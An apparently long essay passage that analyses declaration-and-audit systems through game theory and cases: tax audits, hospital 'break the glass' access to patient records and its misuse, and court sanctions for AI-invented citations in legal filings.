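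Part of the trouble with postal audits may be that people barely notice them. In a survey of known audit recipients, most of those examined in person acknowledged that they had been audited, but most of those examined by post said they had not. Forty percent of postal audit recipients never answered the notices. If an AI company checked its users' declarations by automated email, users could easily overlook or ignore those messages too.

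A single audit may not be enough either. In *One and Done or Repeat Inspections?*, Henning, Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2025) matched audited Ugandan firms with similar unaudited ones between 2013 and 2021. Audits raised value-added tax liabilities among firms that filed consistently, but the whole increase came from firms audited more than once. Ugandan firms and British individuals differ in many ways, so the result hardly refutes the UK finding that random audits have a five-year effect, but it does suggest that in some places taxpayers wait to see whether they will be audited again.

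### When the auditor also has a choice

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but in practice somebody chooses it, and audits cost money. The inspection game includes this choice. Suppose a lie gains the declarer 100, which the declarer keeps even if caught, and the penalty is 400. An audit costs the auditor 10 and always exposes a lie. Each lie caught is worth 50 to the auditor, perhaps in recovered money or credit from superiors.

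If everyone is honest, audits find nothing and the auditor stops doing them. Lying then pays, so people lie. Once enough of them do, auditing becomes worthwhile again, and a high audit rate makes people honest, which returns the game to where it began. The only equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, is one where both sides are unpredictable. Let a be the share of declarations audited and q the share that are lies. The declarer is indifferent between lying and honesty when

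100 − 400a = 0, so a = 25%.

The auditor is indifferent between auditing and leaving a declaration alone when

50q − 10 = 0, so q = 20%.

The audit rate therefore depends on the declarer's stakes, while the lying rate depends on the auditor's. If a legislature doubles the penalty to 800, the audit rate needed to keep declarers indifferent falls to 12.5%. The lying rate stays at 20% because the auditor's stakes have not changed. This is the paradox of penalties, in which a heavier fine reduces auditing but not lying.

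Changes on the auditor's side do affect lying. Each row below changes one number from the starting values.

| Change | Audit rate | Lying rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% |
| Penalty rises from 400 to 800 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Audit cost falls from 10 to 5 | 25% | 10% |
| Value of a caught lie rises from 50 to 100 | 25% | 10% |
| Auditing an honest declarer costs the auditor a further 10 | 25% | 33% |

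In the last row, the auditor faces complaints after auditing honest people. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar cost in a game with the same structure between an AI model and its auditor. The more these complaints hurt the auditor, the more common lying must be before checking anyone is worthwhile.

The paradox also depends on the auditor gaining nothing from the fine. If the auditor kept the fine, a caught lie would be worth 400 to the auditor and the lying rate would be 2.5%. Doubling the fine would then halve the lying rate. But keeping fines would also give auditors a motive to report lies where there are none, which is a good reason not to pay them this way.

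People in laboratories only partly behave as the equilibrium predicts. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) had some participants decide whether to steal money from each other while others decided whether to pay for an inspection. Heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, probably because people respond directly to changes in their own payoffs and are slow to learn that inspections have become rarer. If so, a higher fine may help at first, but the benefit could fade as declarers gain experience.

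Most laboratory research on tax does not test the paradox, because the experimenter usually sets the audit rate. Alm and Malézieux (2025), in *40 years of tax evasion games*, pooled individual data from 70 such papers. They found that audits and fines differ in how they affect whether people evade and how much evaders hide. So even with a fixed audit rate, the two are less interchangeable than the simple deterrence condition implies.

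### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to a rate in advance and declarers believe it. At a penalty of 400 and an audit rate of 26%, a liar faces an expected penalty of 104 for a gain of 100, so a calculating declarer stops lying. For every 1,000 declarations, the auditor carries out 260 audits instead of 250 and eliminates about 200 lies. Raising the penalty also becomes useful again, because at 800 an audit rate of only 13% keeps lying unprofitable. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never leave the auditor worse off when the auditor commits first.

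The promised audit rate is hard to maintain. Under the 26% policy, all 260 audits find nothing, and they cost 2,600. Anyone who judges the audit office by the lies it catches will think it wastes money, and cutting its budget will look harmless until declarers notice. US audits fell by 40% between the tax years 2010 and 2014, according to Boning and colleagues, so taxpayers have reason to doubt that any announced rate will last. A rule that fixes the number of audits and requires names to be drawn at random would be more credible than a statement of intent, especially if the auditor also publishes how many audits it completed. Assessing auditors on whether they carried out the draw properly, rather than on how many liars they found, also helps.

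### Auditing some declarations more than others

An auditor who can commit to one audit rate can also commit to different rates for different declarations. Das and colleagues use the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people on low incomes that is open only to applicants with less than about $2,000 in countable assets. Someone who declares more than that is ineligible, so there is little point in checking their declaration.

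In their model, a person who falsely makes claim k receives pay(k) and, if audited, loses pen(k). To hold the expected value of every lie down to some level u, the auditor checks claim k with probability

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k),

and never checks claims that pay u or less. Suppose three possible claims pay 100, 200 and 300, the penalty is always 400, and everyone qualifies for at least 100. Setting u at 100 gives audit rates of zero, 25% and 50%. At these rates a person entitled to 100 gains nothing by claiming more, and a slightly higher rate makes lying a losing choice. A uniform rate would have to be 50% to deter the same lies, and the auditor would waste money checking people who had claimed the minimum.

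In this model, the best policy sometimes allows some lies. If audits are expensive, the auditor may set u higher, so that people entitled to less than u lie and everyone above that level is honest. Das and colleagues also find that a fixed, published schedule works as well as waiting to see the whole batch of claims before setting the rates. This result assumes, among other things, a crowd so large that no single claim affects the totals. Publishing the schedule lets people check whether the auditor kept to it.

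Taxpayers who lie on a return gain by declaring too little income, so the suspicious returns are those that report low income for the taxpayer's trade. By the same logic, an author's declaration of AI use where the rules allow it hardly needs an audit, except perhaps to check that it is complete.

### What people infer when no audit comes

Declarers seldom know the true audit rate, and they infer it partly from how long they go without an audit. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector lacks that capacity.

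To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that a capable inspector audits 40% of the time and an incapable one 5%, and that the firm initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its inspector is incapable. It expects an audit with probability 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33%. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 400, violations pay only below 25%, so the firm complies. After one period without an audit, the odds that the inspector is incapable rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. After three such periods the chance is about 50%, the expected audit rate has fallen to 23%, and the firm starts to violate. (This ignores the future business that a caught firm loses in Lukyanov's model, which makes the firm more patient.)

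The inspector may have been capable and trying hard all along. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because extra effort does not restore deterrence until it produces an audit the firm can see. The proof assumes that a capable inspector audits more often than an incapable one even at low effort. It shows that a long enough period without visible audits leads to violations, but not that such a period is likely.

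An audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process. In the example, one clean audit after the three silent periods cuts the odds of an incapable inspector to an eighth and raises the expected audit rate to about 36%, above where it started. Authorities that publicise only the cheats they catch miss this effect, because declarers can't tell a year of careful audits that found everyone honest from a year without audits. The IRS also misses it when it audits people by post and they don't realise they have been audited.

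## Hospital records: access first, review afterwards

Tax authorities rely on declarations because they cannot examine every return in advance, while hospitals rely on them because waiting for permission can harm a patient. In many hospital systems, a doctor or nurse without normal access to a patient's electronic record can open it anyway by stating a reason, which serves as the declaration. Computer scientists call this "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. The system shows the record at once and logs who opened it, when and why. Someone may review the entry later, which serves as the audit.

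### Why hospitals chose not to block

Most hospital systems grant access by role, so that a nurse on a surgical ward can read the records of that ward's patients. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Hystad (2014) explains that such rules fall short because a patient's diagnosis may change several times, and each change can send the patient to a department that the rules did not provide for. In a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from carrying out tasks.

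Even a very accurate rule would refuse many legitimate requests. Oslo University Hospital reported more than 100 million lookups a year, according to *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) on four hospital trusts. If a rule wrongly refused one lookup in 10,000, staff there would be refused more than 10,000 times a year, or more than 27 times a day. They might resolve most refusals with a phone call, but some could delay treatment for an unconscious patient. A wrongly allowed lookup usually exposes one patient's information to one curious employee.

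*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, therefore puts availability ahead of privacy in a crisis. Hystad also takes from the thesis the broader point that a hospital system should grant access when in doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems, such as those controlling nuclear plants, refuse it.

The same idea appeared earlier in general computer security. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely consider the risks of not granting access. He described an "optimistic" system, which assumes that each access is legitimate and lets administrators audit it and repair the damage if it was not. Administrators can restore an altered file, but they cannot undo an employee's reading of a diagnosis, so hospitals depend more on deterrence than Povey's system did. Peisert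 and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, likewise compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users.

Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2008), in *Information accountability*, extended the argument to personal information in general. They held that access control and encryption could no longer protect privacy, so laws and systems had to hold people accountable for misuse. Slides from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, define the aim as being able to determine what happened to information after its use and pinpoint any inappropriate use. The computer scientist Butler Lampson argued that security rests largely on deterrence. For example, the prospect of prison may deter a determined burglar whom a front-door lock would not stop.

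### How the exception became routine

Norwegian hospitals have used two kinds of exception to their record access rules, both of which require staff to state a reason. One is for emergencies, and the other is for ordinary needs that the rules miss, such as preparing for a patient who has not yet arrived or finishing work on one who has left. Hystad, citing Rostad's thesis, reports that staff at eight hospitals used the emergency exception 67 times in one month and the general one 54,096 times. The general exception accounted for 17% of all record views.

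Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, had already found a similar pattern in one hospital's logs. Staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a predefined list.

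People who must give a reason many times a day tend to give whichever is quickest. In a project at Rikshospitalet, an Oslo hospital, a third of the most frequent users of the general route did not choose their reason deliberately. One widely used Norwegian system offers options such as "follow-up work", "teaching" and "enquiry from the patient". In tests in 2014, Riksrevisjonen found that the systems at all four trusts accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop.

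This makes misuse harder to detect in two ways. First, there is too much to read. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each of the 54,096 entries, one month's log would take about 9,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for some sixty people. Second, reading an entry reveals little, because "follow-up work" appears as the reason for both proper and improper lookups. A smaller share of entries is therefore audited, and each audit is less likely to recognise a lie, so even the threat of dismissal deters much less.

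The emergency route is much easier to supervise. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, Norwegian guidance for health organisations, requires staff to document the reason for each emergency access and the organisation to follow up every case. Documenting and following up 67 uses a month across eight hospitals is a modest amount of work.

The four trusts checked very few ordinary lookups. The University Hospital of North Norway did 45 log checks between 2011 and 2013, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year. All four said their methods were unsuited to finding snooping, and St. Olavs had found its cases through specific suspicions and patients' tips. But employees who were caught could face severe penalties. The North Norway hospital dismissed two people and gave nine a written warning for breaches registered over those three years.

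Most staff nevertheless said they had never snooped. In the survey of 395 health workers, 17.6% admitted having read a record at least once without a professional reason, as did 13.6% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital in another survey that Hystad cites. Some snoopers presumably denied it, but evidently, as with taxpayers, not everyone breaks the rules when the chance of being caught is low.

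Logging also discouraged some legitimate reading. In the first survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they needed professionally. A hospital that removes the block to protect patients can therefore still expose them to some of the same danger, because staff who fear the audit may not read what they need.

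### An email on the same night

A trial at a large academic medical centre shows that responding to a violation can matter even when no penalty follows immediately. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018. Each had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. On the night of the access, the centre emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. It did not email the other 225.

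Four of the 219 warned employees (2%) accessed records without authorisation again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40%). Those 90 made 326 further unauthorised accesses, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the employee's first. A monthly review would have come too late to prevent many of these.

The centre disciplined nobody until the trial had ended, so the warned employees changed their behaviour before any penalty. They may have expected one, since the email told them the centre could see what they did. The email may also have taught some of them the rule. The centre bans staff from opening the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without prior written authorisation, and an employee worried about a relative might not know this. Of the 326 repeat accesses, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, which fits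 an interest in a particular person better than general browsing. The trial does not show how much of the change came from fear of punishment and how much from learning the rule.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact size of the effect. The paper says the centre chose the warned employees at random, but its title calls the trial nonrandomised. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The monitoring system would miss a warned employee who switched to a colleague's login, and Riksrevisjonen found that staff at two of the four Norwegian trusts had borrowed each other's passwords. But a lot of snooping would have to go undetected to account for the whole gap between 2% and 40%.

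The trial did not test whether monitoring prevents first offences, because everyone in it had already committed one. It also did not test stated reasons. The monitoring system checked whether the employee belonged to the patient's treatment team, much as a tax authority compares a return with an employer's figures. This check works even if employees enter only a full stop as their reason. The email was also specific and arrived within hours, which may be why staff heeded it while many taxpayers overlook a postal audit.

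### Where to send a few inspectors

A hospital that can inspect only a few record lookups has to choose which ones. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this choice. Unlike in the basic inspection game, the hospital commits in advance to a penalty and to a probability of inspecting each lookup. An employee who knows both then picks the most rewarding violation.

In a simple version, a snooper who is inspected loses the gain and incurs a penalty, as in the forfeiture form of the deterrence condition. Suppose there are three records, one of a celebrity, worth 60 to a snooper, and two of ordinary patients, worth 20 each. The penalty is 60, and the hospital can inspect only one record. If it chooses among the three at random, the expected gain from snooping on the celebrity is (2/3 × 60) − (1/3 × 60) = 20. If it instead inspects the celebrity's record with probability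 50% and the others with probability 25% each, the expected gain is zero for all three, and a slightly higher penalty makes it negative.

Blocki and colleagues prove that the best plan generally makes every record with some chance of inspection equally tempting, and that the hospital does not inspect records that would be less tempting even without inspection. They also give an algorithm that finds a plan as close to the best as desired in a manageable time, even with many records.

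The hospital also chooses the penalty. In this model, a harsh penalty harms the hospital even if nobody offends, because fear makes it harder for staff to do their work. The staff who avoided records they needed are an example. But if the penalty in the example fell to 30, the hospital would need about 1.5 inspections on average, instead of one, to remove the gain from snooping.

Publishing the probabilities does not weaken the scheme, because employees still cannot tell which lookups the hospital will pick for review. Blocki and colleagues treat this as an advantage, following the security principle that a protection should work even when everyone knows how it operates.

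Later research makes the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only some lookups, such as managers who review only their own staff. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) tests a related method on access logs that privacy officers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center use for retrospective audits.

These models help with the shortage of inspections, but not with uninformative reasons for lookups. In the basic model, inspecting an improper lookup exposes it, but a Norwegian reviewer might inspect one and see only "follow-up work". Better evidence has to come from elsewhere in the records. A pilot at Oslo University Hospital, which Hystad describes, scored about 7.3 million lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29. People can investigate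 150 lookups properly, but staff who learn which patterns raise the score could avoid them, so some random inspections would still be useful.

Hospitals can also make exceptions rarer. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log described needs that ordinary access rules could cover. For example, if surgeons repeatedly open records the day before an operation, the system could grant them access when someone schedules it. But a hospital can also reduce exceptions by giving everyone wider access. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway granted wider access than it had first wanted, partly because staff found the frequent exceptions cumbersome. With wider access, staff enter fewer empty reasons, but they also look up more records without giving any reason.

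### What made later review workable

Hospitals know their employees by name and their systems log every lookup, so a reviewer can usually trace a suspicious access to a person, though shared passwords make this harder. Hospitals can also fire employees, a penalty few of them could ignore. A company that asks anonymous users why they want an answer from an AI model has neither advantage.

Patients can help with the checking too. Helsenorge's *What does ‘sharing health information’ mean?*, a page on Norway's public health portal, tells patients that they can see who has opened their health information. A patient may recognise the name of a neighbour or former spouse, which a hospital reviewer would not. Patients also have a personal interest in their own records, but this check only works if they read the log.

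One improper lookup usually does limited harm, so it is reasonable to accept some violations to avoid dangerous refusals of access. But a disclosed diagnosis can ruin a relationship or a career, and a patient who expects snooping may withhold facts that the doctor needs. In a 2008 survey by Norway's data protection authority, 17% of respondents had no trust that hospital staff looked at personal information only with good reason.

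Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, does not accept later review as a complete substitute for limits on access. *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* reports fines of 2.5 to 30 million Swedish kronor for seven healthcare providers that had given staff wider access than their work required. IMY says that neither training nor log checks excuse a provider from analysing needs and risks before it grants access. A hospital can follow this rule and still let staff override access limits in an emergency ("break the glass"), as long as it limits their ordinary access to what their work requires.

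## Court filings: signed certifications and invented citations

Hospitals struggle to find anyone with the time and motive to check why an employee opened a record, but in a lawsuit the opposing side has both the time and the motive to check a filing. US courts generally let people draft filings with any tool, including a language model, but someone must sign them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, among other things, that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a non-frivolous argument for changing it. This certification is the declaration, and the opponent and the judge can check it by looking up the cited cases. If the citations are false, the court can punish the signer.

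Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with convincing names and page numbers, or attribute invented quotations to real decisions. Lawyers call both hallucinations. Anyone can expose an invented decision by searching for it in a free legal database. Courts have penalised lawyers for such citations since 2023, but the number of known instances has still grown every year.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to Florida's new rule

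*Mata v. Avianca*, in New York, was the first case to attract wide attention. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, recalls that the plaintiff's brief in *Mata* cited seven nonexistent decisions and named a real judge on the panel in one of them. In June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

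Some courts responded by asking for a separate statement about AI. Elrod's own court, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, drafted a rule requiring every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the thirteen comments it received argued that Rule 11 and similar rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. Other courts went ahead. Sugar (2026) put the number of court orders on AI in filings at 797 by August 2026 in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, a newsletter on AI litigation.

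*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, exposed a weakness in the Rule 11 declaration. Judge Robert Numbers reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer with a 30-year career. In December 2025, Renfer had filed a brief that attributed invented quotations and holdings to real decisions, and his opponent noticed. Renfer told the court that the error was "clerical" and that he had filed an unfinished draft by accident, without mentioning AI. At a hearing in March 2026, he read out a statement that also didn't mention AI, and he admitted using it only when the judge went through the false quotations one by one. He said that on 22 December he discovered he had saved another file over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. The judge didn't believe him, because the deadline was 30 December and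 Renfer had filed on the 23rd.

Judge Numbers issued a public reprimand in late April. He would have gone further, but Renfer had already lost his job, which cost him far more than the fines of $1,000 to $6,000 that other courts had imposed. Numbers relied on the court's inherent authority instead of Rule 11 because Renfer's legal contentions were valid despite the false quotations. On a strict reading, the certification about existing law was therefore true and did not cover the quotations.

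Several of Florida's judicial circuits had required filers to disclose AI use. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit, for example, made them name the program and certify that they had independently verified every factual assertion and citation. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred local courts from imposing such requirements. An amendment to Rule 2.515, issued the same day in May, replaced them with one statewide declaration. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without legal training, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A court can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

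The wording also makes a violation easier to prove. Elsewhere in the rule, signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the clause on citations has no such qualification. A court therefore has to show only that the citation is wrong. Federal judges may have to show more. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in which a New York court held that it needed to find subjective bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer on its own initiative. It found bad faith in the lawyer's refusal to check. Judge Numbers reasoned similarly that anyone who files unchecked AI text in 2026 can foresee what it may contain.

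On 10 July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, published two opinions on invented citations. Judge Grant (2026), in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air, Inc*, rebuked a lawyer whose opening brief relied on at least eight nonexistent decisions. After his opponents pointed this out, he offered to withdraw eight citations, but these were also invented, and none matched the invented ones in his brief. The court referred him to its disciplinary committee.

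In the second opinion, *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit also awarded the opposing side its legal fees for challenging the citations. This in effect pays the opponent for a successful audit, so detection depends less on the court's own budget. Paying auditors by results usually creates a danger that they will invent violations, but the danger is small here because a judge can verify the accusation in minutes.

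### Two thousand cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 entries in late December 2025. The list tripled in less than ten months, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin learned about late.

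People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Vaquill counted the lawyers' entries by year as follows.

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | – |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 times |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | 2.2 times, at an annual rate |

Most of these lawyers paid nothing, since only 158 of the 587 entries record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000. The sums can include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties, and the largest, about $110,000, includes both. A professional sanction appears in 116 entries. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. The heaviest part of the penalty fell on someone who had not signed the declaration, as it did with the co-authors at ICML.

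How a lawyer responds once invented citations are discovered also affects the sanction. Judge Numbers contrasted Renfer with a federal public defender who reported the invented cases in her own filing and was simply allowed to file a corrected version. The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and mentioned AI only when the court asked about it directly. She had to pay $2,500, and Judge Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more candid. Mealey's *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI* (2026) reports on a lawyer in Georgia who initially denied using AI. These cases also differ in other ways, such as the number of inventions, so they don't show exactly how much dishonesty adds to a sanction, but they do give lawyers good reason to admit the problem early.

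### Fines and carelessness

A tax evader gains from the lie itself. A lawyer gains almost nothing from citing a decision that does not exist, when a real one would serve better and could not be exposed. The gain comes from skipping the check. Let c be what it costs to check a draft, b the lawyer's own estimate of the chance that it contains an invention, p the chance that somebody finds the invention after filing, and S the sanction. Checking is worthwhile if

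b × p × S ≥ c.

This is the deterrence condition with one more factor, how likely the lawyer thinks it is that the draft contains an invented citation. Suppose that checking costs $500 in time, that opponents and judges catch half of all invented citations, and that the sanction is $3,000. The lawyer will check only if they think the chance of an invented citation is at least one in three. A sanction of $30,000 lowers that threshold to one in thirty. But if the lawyer is certain that the draft is clean, no sanction is large enough to make them check.

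Much of the evidence points to carelessness of this kind. The lawyer in *Akerlund* submitted more invented material after his opponents had shown that they were checking, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* put a false citation into his reply to an order about false citations. A liar who weighed the risks would have done neither, since p, the chance of being caught, was by then close to one. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it.

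Some lawyers say they did not understand the tool. One with forty years of experience expressed remorse for his "blind reliance" on Microsoft's Copilot, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. This excuse has become harder to accept. After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison thought the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois lawyer who said she knew AI could hallucinate but not that it could make up case law. She and other lawyers at her firm had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had also sanctioned her over citations from ChatGPT.

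Her account is more believable as a description of b than of ignorance. She expected other partners to review the draft, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. Someone can know that language models invent cases and still assume that a particular draft is fine because a colleague will read it or the tool comes from a respected legal publisher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If each answer independently had a 17% chance of containing an error, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Newer tools may do better, but b would have to be very low for skipping the check to make sense.

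Lawyers do seem to calculate later, when the court asks what happened. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces an order about a New York lawyer who told the court in a sworn statement that she had compared her citations with the original sources by hand. The judge called this obviously false, because a comparison would have exposed the invented citations at once. A lawyer who conceals AI use knows that the statement is misleading and hopes to get away with it. Ordinary deterrence therefore applies much better to this second declaration than to the signature on the brief.

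### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, and courts seldom fine them. A May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database lists 45 US decisions, from a period of about two weeks, in which the AI user was either a lawyer or a self-represented person. Nine of the 18 entries for lawyers record a sum of money, but none of the 27 for self-represented people do. Sixteen of those 27 record a warning.

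The leniency is understandable. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database at Stanford, as saying that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap AI tools. Many of them probably believe what the tool tells them, and a harsher fine would not change that. They also risk losing their case. An appeals court in Iowa, for example, refused to consider arguments that a litigant without a lawyer had not supported with valid authority (the database lists two invented cases in the filing).

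Further penalties seem unable to deter a few litigants. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports on a former Florida lawyer with a fraud conviction who allegedly overwhelmed a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. In November 2026 an appeals court banned him from filing on his own behalf in the case, which is a form of blocking.

Still, lawyers' entries rose from 14 to 207 in one year, even though lawyers have a licence to protect. Weak penalties for people without a lawyer cannot explain that increase.

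### What a rising count can show

Some judges have concluded that the penalties are too small. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) wrote that time was showing, "quickly and loudly", that reprimands and modest fines do not deter enough. Numbers likewise called for "more punitive sanctions". Their main evidence is that cases keep coming, but the count depends on several things besides deterrence:

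recorded cases = N × h × u × p.

Here N is the number of AI-assisted filings, h is the share of drafts that contain an invented citation, u is the share of those drafts that the signer files uncorrected, and p is the share of false filings that end up in a recorded decision. Penalties work mainly by lowering u.

Suppose that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation, signers miss 20% of these, and courts record 10% of the misses. The database gains 200 cases. The next year, people file three times as many documents, signers miss only 10% of the drafts with invented citations, and courts record 20% of the misses. The database then gains 300,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 600 cases. The count has tripled even though the penalties have halved the rate at which signers miss invented citations.

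Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so the count of known cases isn't enough to determine whether deterrence failed. For growing use alone to explain the figures for lawyers, AI-assisted filings would have had to multiply by about fifteen between 2024 and 2025, then slightly more than double. The doubling is plausible, but a fifteenfold rise in a year seems too large, even allowing for the delay between a filing and the decision about it, so better detection and reporting probably contributed. Opponents have learned to look for invented citations, and judges more readily suspect AI when they see one. The database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" in 321 of the lawyers' entries. Before 2023, a judge might have treated the same citation as ordinary sloppiness, and there was no database to report it to.

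Another type of error may be getting harder to detect. Elrod observes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real decisions, which a reader can miss unless they open the decision and search for the words. Numbers warned that some judges lack the time to verify every citation and that not every client can pay a lawyer to do it. Some rulings have already relied on invented authorities. Charlotin's list includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled for this reason. It also includes a Georgia case in which a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented and misrepresented decisions, and the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order.

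Random audits would show how common invented citations are, which the database cannot. A court could draw 1,000 filings a year, check every citation whether or not anyone had complained, and publish the share of filings with inventions, much as random tax audits are used to estimate how much income people hide. Repeating this each year would show whether carelessness was falling. The audits would also find false citations in cases where the opponent could not afford to check.

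### Whether a separate AI declaration helps

Supporters of AI certificates can argue that they remind people to check citations when the reminder is most useful. A lawyer in a hurry has to write "I have checked every citation" just above the signature, and a person without a lawyer may learn from the form that AI tools invent cases. Rule 11 gives no such warning, since people sign filings without rereading the rule. Courts and employers have also required certificates after a violation. According to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a firm whose lawyers it had sanctioned. Mondaq (2026) reports that the New Orleans city attorney's office, where two lawyers resigned over AI errors, now requires staff to disclose AI use and to certify once a year that they follow the policy. A yearly certificate is a poor reminder, though, because staff don't sign it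 at the time of filing.

The Fifth Circuit was persuaded by the objection that the certificate duplicates a duty lawyers already have. Florida's justices added that people who file in several courts faced a patchwork of local rules. The disclosure itself is also hard to audit. Courts can easily prove that a case does not exist, but they often cannot establish how it got into a brief. The database lists the tool as implied or unidentified in 466 of the 587 lawyers' entries. A check that catches a false citation would often miss a false statement that "no AI was used."

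Deciding which tools such a rule should cover is also hard. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit listed LexisNexis among its examples of traditional or non-AI research tools, apparently to exempt them from disclosure. But Charlotin's database attributes three invented cases in a California filing to a LexisNexis AI product. Florida's present rule avoids this problem by holding people responsible for the content whatever tool they used, as the ORI guidance does for researchers.

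Florida's approach therefore seems better for proving violations. The certificate may be better at preventing them, but nobody has shown that it is. Researchers could test this in Florida, where some circuits lost their certificates in June 2026 and others presumably never had one, by checking random samples of filings from both groups before and after the change.

### Checking citations at the moment of filing

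Software could catch many invented citations before a judge or opponent sees them. Charlotin has built a reference checker called PelAIkan, which *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) describes as a way to catch hallucinations before they reach a court. A court's electronic filing system could also look up each cited decision and reject any document that cites one it can't find. This would work on careless lawyers and on people who have never heard of hallucinations, because it doesn't depend on anyone fearing a penalty. This kind of blocking is also much easier than filtering dual-use requests, because it doesn't require knowing who is asking or why.

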